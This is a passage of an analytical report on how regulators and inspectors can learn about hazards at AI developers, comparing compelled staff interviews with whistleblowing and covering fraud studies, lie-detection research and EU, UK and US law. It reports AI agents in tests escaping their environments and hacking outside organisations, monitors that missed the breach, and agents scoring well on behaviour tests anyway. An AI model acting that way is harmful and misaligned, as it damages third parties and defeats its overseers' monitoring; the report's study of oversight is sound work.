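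OpenAI's own account partly supports the warning. Some monitoring worked, and alerts went off on 27 June and 5 July, but staff misjudged how serious they were. However, the company wrote that the safeguards in its public products, which it had not applied in the tests, would have identified the attack as unsafe. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident with new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. It is easier to catch a known attack, but the result suggests that the two employees had identified a real weakness that the company could have reduced.

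According to 杨, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their systems left test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI was uniquely careless.

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote again on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they pointed out that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. The omission was serious, because Congress would have learned from the warnings that executives had heard about the problem and chosen speed. But the reply was not necessarily false, because OpenAI may never have been asked directly about warnings from staff. The unanswered questions Casar listed in September did not include one about them.

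The new letter contained 11 sets of questions, due on 13 November. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered them.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers agree on little about the reasons.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company called this a breach of trust and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Constantin wrote that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the breach for METR.

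The researchers say that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and that talking to outside organisations was part of their jobs. Koch and the other two advocates wrote that Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the groups investigating the breach. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and reported it within minutes.

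These accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still say more than the company allows, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as confidential. The messages could have settled much of this, but if they have disappeared, the only evidence may be what the participants remember. Using disappearing messages is poor evidence that someone passed on secrets, because many people use them for ordinary privacy. It was still an unwise choice for anyone who might later need to prove what they had said.

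The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The description assumes part of what is in dispute and doesn't fit the researchers' own account well, since they say they were doing their assigned work rather than reporting wrongdoing. In their letter, the Democrats asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information.

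Whoever is right, the dismissals will probably make OpenAI's employees more careful about talking to outsiders. The researchers predicted that safety staff would be afraid to raise concerns. Nine researchers answered questions openly for METR's investigation, but staff interviewed in future will know what happened to a colleague who dealt with evaluators. Embedded evaluators, discussed in a later section, would also need staff to talk openly. Some employees might leak anonymously instead, which would give outsiders more facts but fewer chances to ask follow-up questions.

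Outsiders should also be less reassured by silence from OpenAI's staff after October 2026 than by silence before then, for the reason given in the invented example at the start.

### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026, three former researchers at AI companies testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, testified voluntarily. He had resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena, a power the council rarely uses. The subpoenas probably made little difference to what they said, since both had already criticized the companies publicly.

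Headlines concentrated on the witnesses' forecasts. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, also reported several statements about things that had already happened. The two kinds of statement need different treatment:

| Witness | Statement about what has happened | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI writes most of the code at these companies, and people no longer check it very carefully | Humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI |
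| Kokotajlo | OpenAI took days to discover the breach | Developers will get much worse at noticing when AI has gone wrong |
| Turner | Google signed a Pentagon deal while executives were still evaluating the limits he had proposed | The chance of an AI takeover is roughly one in three |

Coxon's statement about code is valuable because he had been doing the work until a few weeks earlier. An inspector could test it by measuring how long engineers spend reviewing AI-written changes and how many mistakes they miss. The statement is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about the other companies, where he was not working at the time.

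Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, so he had no firsthand knowledge of the breach. He was right that the company took days to find out, but the council could have read that in OpenAI's report. He also said that the agents had received reasonable-looking scores on tests of whether they behaved as intended. If so, that is more important, because the tests would have missed the problem. The test results could confirm his claim.

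Turner knew firsthand that he had sent Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. He said that Hassabis had passed them to two policy executives who never finished evaluating them. Those executives know better than he does what they did, and their emails would show it. The opinion piece he later wrote with Koch can't corroborate his testimony.

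Documents cannot check the forecasts in the same way. The witnesses have relevant expertise, and a council deciding how cautious to be might reasonably want their opinions. But Coxon's figure is above one half and Turner's is about a third, and working at an AI company did not give either of them a way to measure the chance. A subpoena does not make a forecast more reliable, because a witness can sincerely believe a forecast that turns out to be badly wrong.

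Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified at the same council hearing that their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were focused on safety, according to the Associated Press' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Gioino reported that they could not say how big the risk was. That may have been the more honest answer, given how little anyone knows, but it was also the safe one for employees speaking for their companies.

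The former staff gave the council more claims it could check. An official could follow up the unread code, the test scores or the 25 pages, but not a general assurance about safety. Neither panel was a balanced sample, though. Two of the former employees had left their last employers in protest, the companies' representatives were speaking for the firms that paid them, and researchers who had looked at the same systems and were not worried had little reason to come.

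## What studies of many cases and of interviewing show

The six cases have a bias much like that of the New York witnesses, since people study Boeing or Horizon only because a problem became public. There is no scandal to write about when a regulator's routine question to an engineer leads to the replacement of a cracked part, or when an inspector quickly dismisses an employee's report of an imaginary fault. Famous cases therefore probably make interviews look less productive, and volunteers more accurate, than they are. Curveball's false claims are an exception, but they became famous only because a war followed.

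Larger samples reduce this bias without removing it. The most useful ones concern fraud rather than engineering.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify the person or organization that first exposed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against US firms with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed cases that looked weak, such as those judges had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216. All are strictly allegations, because the companies settled before any verdict and hardly ever admitted wrongdoing.

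The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the exposure. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. At the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually described as the whistleblower. A research assistant and at least one of the three researchers coded each case separately, and the researchers recoded every case a year later. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the dates the researchers chose, which suggests that they had usually found the right event.

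Companies' own internal controls brought out 64 of the frauds. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152, which Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) broke down in full:

| Who first exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
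| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

In Dyck and colleagues' study, employees exposed more frauds than any other single group, but the SEC and the industry regulators together exposed 20%, slightly more than employees did. Some industry regulators found a fraud while using their powers to demand information about something else. This modestly supports compulsion, although the study doesn't separate interviews from inspections and document demands. The employees' share may also be too low, because the researchers could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist or a short seller.

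Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can receive between 15% and 30% of what it recovers. Such cases are common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for other differences between industries, which suggests that many employees elsewhere know about frauds and keep quiet.

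Tips matter even more in the surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the detection of 43% of the frauds, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). The ACFE report attributes 55% of tips to employees, 21% to customers and 11% to vendors. Multiplying 43% by 55% suggests that employees' tips exposed roughly 24% of all the cases. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) also put the share detected by tips at 43%, more than three times the share for the next most common method.

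These frauds mostly differ from those in the shareholder lawsuits. In occupational fraud, people cheat the organisation they work for, so its managers usually want to hear about it. An employee who tells a regulator about a dangerous product, by contrast, may cost the employer billions. The median loss in the 2026 survey was only $104,000.

Volunteers also seem to help after an investigation has begun. For *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) matched whistleblowers' allegations from government files with every American enforcement action for misleading accounts. Cases with a whistleblower ended in larger fines and longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the researchers counted 145 such cases in an earlier draft and estimated that whistleblowers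 lengthened the whole process by ten months on average. Both findings on timing could be true if whistleblowers help regulators start sooner but give them more to investigate.

Whistleblowers may not have caused the larger penalties, because employees may be more willing to report serious frauds, which would have led to heavier penalties anyway. Call and colleagues also measured the outcomes of cases, not the accuracy of what whistleblowers said.

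### Why fraud is an imperfect guide to engineering hazards

All these figures cover only detected frauds. Dyck and colleagues acknowledged that their data missed frauds that nobody caught and those that companies stopped before the public heard. If only a third of large frauds ever came out (an invented figure), employees would have exposed about 6% of all large frauds, compared with 17% of the detected frauds in the first study. The ranking could also change if some groups are better at finding the frauds that are easy to find.

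Someone who commits fraud usually knows about it, but a dangerous engineering design may result from several people each knowing only part of the problem, as with MCAS at Boeing. Insiders cannot report such a danger until someone connects what they each know. Engineering hazards also come to light through accidents, and short sellers and financial analysts may have little chance of noticing them earlier.

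The fraud studies therefore support the general conclusion that outsiders should not depend on only one channel. They don't show that employees would expose 17% of design faults or that industry regulators would expose 13%.

### Unfounded tips and retaliation

None of these studies gives the share of tips that turn out to be wrong, and the value of a volunteered report depends mostly on that share. ACFE's figures include only tips about cases of fraud, and the shareholder study left out cases that looked baseless.

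The closest evidence concerns rewards. In a summary of their findings, Dyck and colleagues wrote that paying whistleblowers in health care did not seem to produce an excessive number of frivolous lawsuits. This is mildly encouraging, but it may not apply to anonymous tips, which take a few minutes to send, while a lawsuit takes time and usually a lawyer.

A regulator's complaint files would be a better source because they include tips that produced no result, but researchers would still need to separate claims that investigators disproved from claims they could not settle. For example, Sam Salehpour's warning about gaps in the Boeing 787 would have counted as unsubstantiated for a long time, and nobody has shown it to be false.

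Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of cases where an employee exposed a fraud under their own name, the employee claimed to have been fired, forced to quit or given significantly different work as a result. Many said they would not do it again. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, no individual came forward by name.

The 82% figure rests on very few people. Employees exposed about 26 of the 152 cases, so only around 14 would have involved a named employee. The figure is also based on the employees' allegations rather than court findings. On the other hand, people who expected the worst retaliation may have said nothing, and the figure would not include them. The protection that Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had no detectable effect on how many frauds employees exposed.

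### How well people recognise lies

Unlike the reader of a leaked memo, an interviewer can ask follow-up questions and watch the witness answer, but experiments suggest that watching helps very little in detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or other help. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

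The likelihood ratio shows how little such a judgement is worth:

P(judged a lie, given a lie) / P(judged a lie, given the truth) = 0.47 / 0.39 ≈ 1.2

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that an engineer is lying. That estimate should rise only to 34% if the engineer then seems dishonest, and fall to 27% if the engineer seems honest. Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026) noted in *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use* that experience adds little, citing research in which investigators did only marginally better than other people.

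The 54% figure also depends on how many of the statements in the experiments were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examined Bond and DePaulo's data and noted that researchers nearly always use equal numbers of lies and truths. If only one statement in ten were a lie and the recognition rates stayed the same, people would be right about 60% of the time. If nine in ten were lies, they would be right about 48% of the time. An interviewer's overall success rate can therefore look better because most witnesses are honest.

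### Holding back the evidence

Interviewers judge truthfulness better when they compare what a witness says with what they already know. In the Strategic Use of Evidence technique, the interviewer first asks for a free account without revealing the evidence. A guilty person who doesn't know about a security video may deny having been in the building, while an innocent person has less reason to hide having been there. The interviewer then reveals the evidence in stages, perhaps saying first that "information" places the suspect in the area, then naming the street, and later mentioning the video. At each stage, a liar has to contradict the evidence or change their story.

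In an experiment published in 2006, 82 police trainees each questioned a different mock suspect, who was either lying or telling the truth. Trainees who had learned the technique judged 85.4% of their suspects correctly, while the others judged 56.1% correctly. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when questioned by trained interviewers, which gave those interviewers a better sign of lying than body language.

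A 2016 test with 59 American law enforcement officers had a weaker result. Trained officers were right 65% of the time and untrained ones 43%. Training seems to have helped, but if the two groups were about the same size, 65% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

In a newer test, Li and colleagues randomly assigned 78 non-professional interviewers in China to receive no training, instruction in the technique, or instruction followed by two practice interviews with AI programs playing lying suspects. Each interviewer then had up to ten minutes to question a human volunteer about leaving a bag at a railway station.

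| Training | All suspects judged correctly | Truthful suspects believed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 23.1% |
| Instruction | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Instruction and practice | 88.5% | 100% |

Instruction alone did not improve overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Instruction with practice did, compared with no training, but its advantage over instruction alone fell just short of significance. The three groups caught liars about equally well. The improvement came from believing honest people, whom untrained interviewers had wrongly judged to be lying more than three-quarters of the time. UN inspectors and intelligence analysts faced that problem in Iraq, where the central denial was true.

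This may carry over only partly to an interview with an engineer. The truthful volunteers were mostly open about what they had done, whereas an honest engineer may be cautious for fear of losing a job. The researchers forbade suspects to stay silent or answer "no comment", because no interviewing technique works on someone who won't talk. They also counted "I can't remember exactly" as contradicting the evidence. That makes sense when a volunteer has just learned the facts for the experiment, but it would make ordinary forgetting look like deceit when an engineer is asked about a form signed seven years ago.

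The wider research is encouraging but limited. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually. It advised considerable caution about the size of some effects because small studies appeared to have distorted the estimates. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a briefing for police, recommends training interviewers to adapt the technique because real interviews are less predictable than laboratory ones.

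Holding back evidence also conflicts with the advance notice that many official bodies give. Sukumar's *Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* describes lawyers' objections that the practice undermines the right to a fair defence and prevents a suspect's lawyer from giving effective advice. A British inquiry that sends witnesses a list of subjects in advance gives up some of the surprise, though it may get better-prepared answers. The House staff gave up the remaining surprise by putting their findings directly to Michael Teal, so he had no opportunity to contradict the records.

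### Accusing a witness and helping one remember

Investigators who believe they already know the answer may press a witness to admit it. In *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024) combined 29 experiments on interview methods, mostly with American college students. Researchers accused participants of wrongdoing and knew who was guilty. In the accusatory approach, interviewers assumed guilt and might reject denials, exaggerate the evidence or suggest that confessing would bring leniency. In the information-gathering approach, they built rapport, asked for a full account and then used the evidence to question it.

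The odds of a false confession were 4.41 times as high when interviewers accused people as when they gathered information, though the estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.77 to 10.97. At 4.41 times the odds, if a hypothetical 5% of innocent people confessed when interviewers gathered information, about 19% would confess when accused.

Accusation produced somewhat fewer true confessions than information-gathering, but the difference was not statistically significant. Catlin and colleagues state in their plain-language summary that information-gathering produces more true confessions than accusation, which is a stronger claim than their results support. There is better evidence that information-gathering produces more true confessions than simply asking people whether they did it.

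The experiments give good reason to worry about leading questions, especially when agreeing would end an unpleasant interview. An engineer may accept an investigator's mistaken theory of a failure, though this is not quite a false confession. Hussein Kamel's figure for Iraq's biological warheads is weaker evidence because an inspector had suggested it to him.

Most witnesses to a technical failure are not suspects, and their main difficulty may be remembering. In a cognitive interview, the interviewer asks the witness to picture the original setting, report every detail, however trivial, and perhaps go through events in a different order. *The cognitive interview* (1999) combined 42 studies of nearly 2,500 interviewees. The technique increased the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations, normally considered a large effect, and the number of incorrect ones by 0.28. Accuracy hardly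 changed, with 85% of details correct compared with 82% in ordinary interviews.

The cognitive interview therefore increases the number of details more than their accuracy. If an ordinary interview produced 100 details, 82 would be correct and 18 wrong. A cognitive interview that produced 140 would have about 119 correct and 21 wrong. An investigator who could check the details against documents would gladly accept three more errors for 37 more correct details, but a court with no other evidence might not. The gain in correct details was larger when people had taken part in an event than when they had watched a film of it, which is promising for interviews with engineers who did the work themselves. But the studies used staged events and films, not design meetings from years earlier.

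### The comparison that would settle the question

None of these studies directly compares the accuracy of compelled regulatory interviews with that of voluntary disclosures. The fraud researchers counted who exposed each case but did not measure how many of those people's statements were true. The lie-detection figures measure how well people judge statements, not how often witnesses tell the truth. The volunteers in the experiments did not risk losing their careers or being prosecuted for perjury.

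Studies of real interrogations have the opposite weakness. The protocol for Catlin and colleagues' review, also titled *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, notes that such studies cannot establish who was guilty. Researchers therefore can't tell how many of the confessions they count were true.

A regulator that already inspects many similar firms could run a better test by randomly assigning some to compelled staff interviews and others to a well-publicised, legally protected way of reporting concerns. Random assignment matters because regulators normally compel interviews after something has gone wrong, while volunteers choose when to come forward. Inspectors would then examine the equipment and records at every firm, including those where nobody had mentioned a problem, to find hazards that both channels had missed.

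Reviewers who did not know whether a statement came from a compelled interview or a voluntary disclosure would check it against the inspection findings. They would record whether it was true, whether the regulator already knew it, and how long before any harm it arrived. Statements from the sound firms would provide the missing false-alarm rate.

The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose 80% of statements from compelled interviews and 70% of statements from volunteers were true. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 290 checkable statements from each channel. In practice, researchers would need more, because colleagues at the same firm often repeat one another. Volunteers might take years to supply that many statements.

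A cheaper study could use past accident investigations in which physical evidence had established the cause. Researchers could check the interview transcripts and earlier tips against that finding. They would learn something about how accurate the statements were and when people made them, but the sample would again contain only cases where something had gone wrong.

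## Questioning AI company staff: legal powers, protections and proposals

Regulators have to act before an experiment shows whether compelled interviews or voluntary disclosures are more accurate. Most of their existing powers over AI developers concern documents and models rather than people. In the European Union, for example, officials can demand a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), but they seem to have no direct power to make the engineer who trained it answer questions.

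### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

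Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. Although this could resemble an interview, the developer can presumably choose who speaks for it. That person may know the answers only secondhand, like a company's chosen witness in a deposition.

Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% of turnover for those failures.

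According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the detailed rules for evaluations in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect on 10 August. The Commission can ask for source code, weights and "all levels of access granted to employees". It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for a company to prepare for the tests. A company can easily rehearse a witness before an interview.

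The regulation does not mention interviewing staff. The law firm Orrick (2024) had already concluded that the AI Act does not directly empower the Commission to conduct interviews, take statements or carry out inspections. The firm noted an exception when the Commission acts as a market surveillance authority, a body that checks products on sale. The Commission can take on this role, and then inspect sites, when the same company makes both a model and the product built on it.

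Officials therefore depend mainly on written answers. A company risks a fine if its reply is incomplete or misleading, so it has a reason to ask its staff what they know. But whoever drafts the reply may not ask the right people. The Post Office denied that Horizon could be accessed remotely, although one of its employees had known of a case. An official who could speak to several engineers separately would be more likely to notice such a gap.

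### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October 2026 that its first information requests went to developers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). During tests, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's had hacked three outside organisations.

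Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient. This modestly supports compulsion, since a company that volunteers documents can leave out awkward ones. The replies to the formal requests are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether compulsion produced anything new.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission can use its powers before opening formal proceedings, and in an urgent case it can order a company to keep a model off the market at that stage.

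The AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers will be weakest before a model is released, when outsiders have few other ways to learn about it.

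### Laws that reach employees directly

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines, gives the Commission more access to staff. Article 68 lets it interview anyone who consents. Under Article 69, officials inspecting a company can ask employees to explain facts or documents and can record their answers. The Commission can fine a company that fails to correct an employee's misleading answer.

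The penalty falls on the company, so these sessions are closer to formal interviews than to compelled ones. The penalty gives the company a reason to correct mistakes, but also to coach its employees. The powers apply to an AI developer only if it runs a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as very large, and only for investigations of that service.

Under section 106 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can require current and former employees of a company it is investigating to attend an interview and answer questions. Refusing without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly giving a false answer, is a crime. Witnesses do not have to reveal legally privileged information, such as confidential advice from their lawyers.

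As Parliament passed it, the Act covers only some AI services. It covers a chatbot if users can share its output or their own custom chatbots with other users on the service. It also covers AI tools that search several websites or databases, and those that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that only talks privately to one user and does none of these things.

The investigation must also concern a duty under the Act, such as protecting children from harmful content. Ofcom could therefore ask an engineer why a chatbot's filters had failed, but probably not why an unreleased model had internet access during a hacking test.

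### American subpoenas and bills

The United States has no general federal regulator for advanced AI, but several bodies can compel AI company staff to testify about matters within their remit. Congressional committees and criminal grand juries can issue subpoenas. The Federal Trade Commission can demand testimony about whether a company deceived consumers, and the SEC about whether it deceived investors.

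These powers are strong once officials suspect something the powers cover. They are less useful for finding a hazard nobody has suspected, especially one that breaks no law. Congress can compel testimony only if a majority wants it, and the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in 2026 were in the minority. Witnesses can still claim the privilege against self-incrimination, subject to the immunity rules described earlier.

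Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably talk to staff regularly, without waiting for a scandal. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

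### Who is protected for speaking up

An employee who volunteers information has to judge whether the law will protect them, often before knowing how serious the problem is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI companies more transparent. Three months later, the state passed a law, SB 53, that applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

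The table compares it with the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, and with a federal bill.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's AI rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
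| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who learned of the breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities; the public in some circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or a manager |

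SB 53's protection for staff who make disclosures is fairly narrow. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who notices that nobody is reading the security alerts may not know whether the consequences could be that severe. The engineer may also not be covered, because the law protects only staff responsible for certain safety risks.

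SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists or independent evaluators such as METR, whose contacts with staff figured in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers. The law therefore would not have protected the OpenAI employees for telling The New York Times that they had warned executives about monitoring, although other laws might have.

The law does require the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform directors and officers about reports at least quarterly. Such a channel might have helped the GM employee whose warning about the Impala led to no action, but outsiders would still not have learned of the warning unless somebody told them.

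The EU rules cover more people. The AI Office opened a secure reporting channel in November 2025, and the Directive's protection for reports about the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Whistleblowers who go public stay protected if, for example, the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and a breach, so someone who makes an honest mistake about the research exemption might still be protected. But member states enforce the Directive through their own laws, so it may do little to help a researcher employed in San Francisco.

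Volunteers should also find out who will see what they send. Under the European Commission's 2026 rules, anyone who voluntarily gives it documents for formal proceedings agrees that it may grant access to them. After sending a company its preliminary findings, the Commission normally lets a few of the company's outside lawyers and experts read the file without redactions, though they must not pass on the contents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm to the person who supplied it. These limits offer some protection, but a memo that went to only three people may still be traceable to its source.

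Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. Under the bill, employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, and could not sign these rights away. Congress does not appear to have passed it. If the bill is still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

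None of the three pays whistleblowers a reward, although employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in health care, where rewards are common. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Rewards might also attract false claims about AI companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests paying only for allegations that can be independently confirmed.

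It is hard to say how many worried employees keep quiet. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has designed an anonymous survey asking staff at six leading AI developers about their concerns and how they disclose them. The results could help outsiders judge how strongly a lack of disclosures suggests a lack of concerns, though people with concerns may be more likely to respond.

### Regular interviews with researchers

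Officials could also ask staff what they have noticed before anyone has to become a whistleblower. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) propose that a US government agency regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month. Officials would ask about the models' most impressive and most worrying abilities, how much AI was speeding up research, and the company's safety plans and culture.

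The proposal addresses a gap in ordinary reporting rules. Under a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, developers had to send the government their safety test results. But if researchers noticed a dangerous ability by chance, outside a formal test, the company did not have to report it. Monthly interviews could bring out such observations while researchers still remembered them clearly.

Routine interviews would also make speaking up easier. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, some employees worry about national security but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Answering a question at a routine meeting takes less courage than finding and calling a government hotline, although the paper also recommends a hotline.

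Interviews need not burden companies much. If officials interviewed ten researchers at each of five companies, each for an hour a month, the interviews would take 600 hours a year. Preparation would add to this, especially if every researcher brought a lawyer. Governments may have more trouble finding enough people who understand the answers. Christoph describes the EU's AI Office as significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a senior official may dismiss a good report because they don't see why it matters.

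A company could coach its researchers or offer only its most loyal ones for interview. Officials could make this harder by choosing the interviewees themselves, speaking to people from different teams separately and asking to see the records behind an answer. Routine meetings give a company time to prepare, so they are poorly suited to the interviewing technique of holding back evidence. But an official who hears from the same team every month may notice when its answers change.

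### Hiding the informant

Interviews are hard to keep confidential when the employer knows who attended and how long each one lasted. If most meetings take 20 minutes and one takes two hours, managers can guess who had something to report. Baker and colleagues suggest giving every employee a visit of equal length, in an inspector-controlled building near the company's offices. They designed this for international agreements in which a government might try to hide a violation, but a domestic regulator could use the same approach.

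Equal visits hide who talked, but inspectors' later questions can reveal what was said. If only three people knew about a failed test and inspectors asked about it the following week, managers would have a short list of suspects. Inspectors could wait before acting or find a second source for the same fact, but a delay might be dangerous.

Baker and colleagues also propose a way for employees to check their employer's claims without revealing trade secrets. The company would enter statements about its work into a computer. An employee would read the ones relevant to their own job, on a screen hidden from both the company's representative and the inspector, and report any that were wrong. The inspector would learn that a statement was false without seeing the company's code.

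One proposal would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions, partly to protect secrets. This makes sense between rival countries that suspect each other of spying. A domestic regulator that did the same would lose much of the benefit of talking to people, because an agreed list can't include a danger that nobody has thought of. The broad questions that Wasil and colleagues suggest are better for finding unknown problems but reveal more about the company's research. A regulator could reasonably accept that drawback if its officials were bound to secrecy.

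Interviewing many people works best when many people know about a violation. If *n* employees know and each would independently reveal it with probability *p*, then:

P(at least one reveals it) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, of whom 85 were core contributors. Suppose each person who knew of a violation had a 2% chance of revealing it (an invented figure). The chance that at least one would reveal it would then be 99.7% if all 287 knew, 82% if only the core contributors knew, and 18% if ten people knew. The real chances would probably be lower, because colleagues share loyalties and may have got the same advice from one lawyer.

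A company or government with something to hide would therefore tell as few people as possible, and choose them carefully. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that enough secrecy and loyalty might defeat both interviews and whistleblower schemes. Automation could also reduce the number of people who know, even if nobody intends to hide anything, because a project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need only a few.

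### The chemical weapons precedent

Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for interviewing AI researchers under an international agreement. The convention's verification annex gives international inspectors the right to interview staff at chemical plants, but representatives of the inspected country are present and can object to questions they consider irrelevant.

An engineer at a chemical plant can therefore expect a government official to hear every answer. In Iraq, UN inspectors could request private interviews, but scientists could refuse. An agreement on AI would need to allow private interviews and protect the people who attend them. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but this oversight could frighten a researcher whose government was behind the violation.

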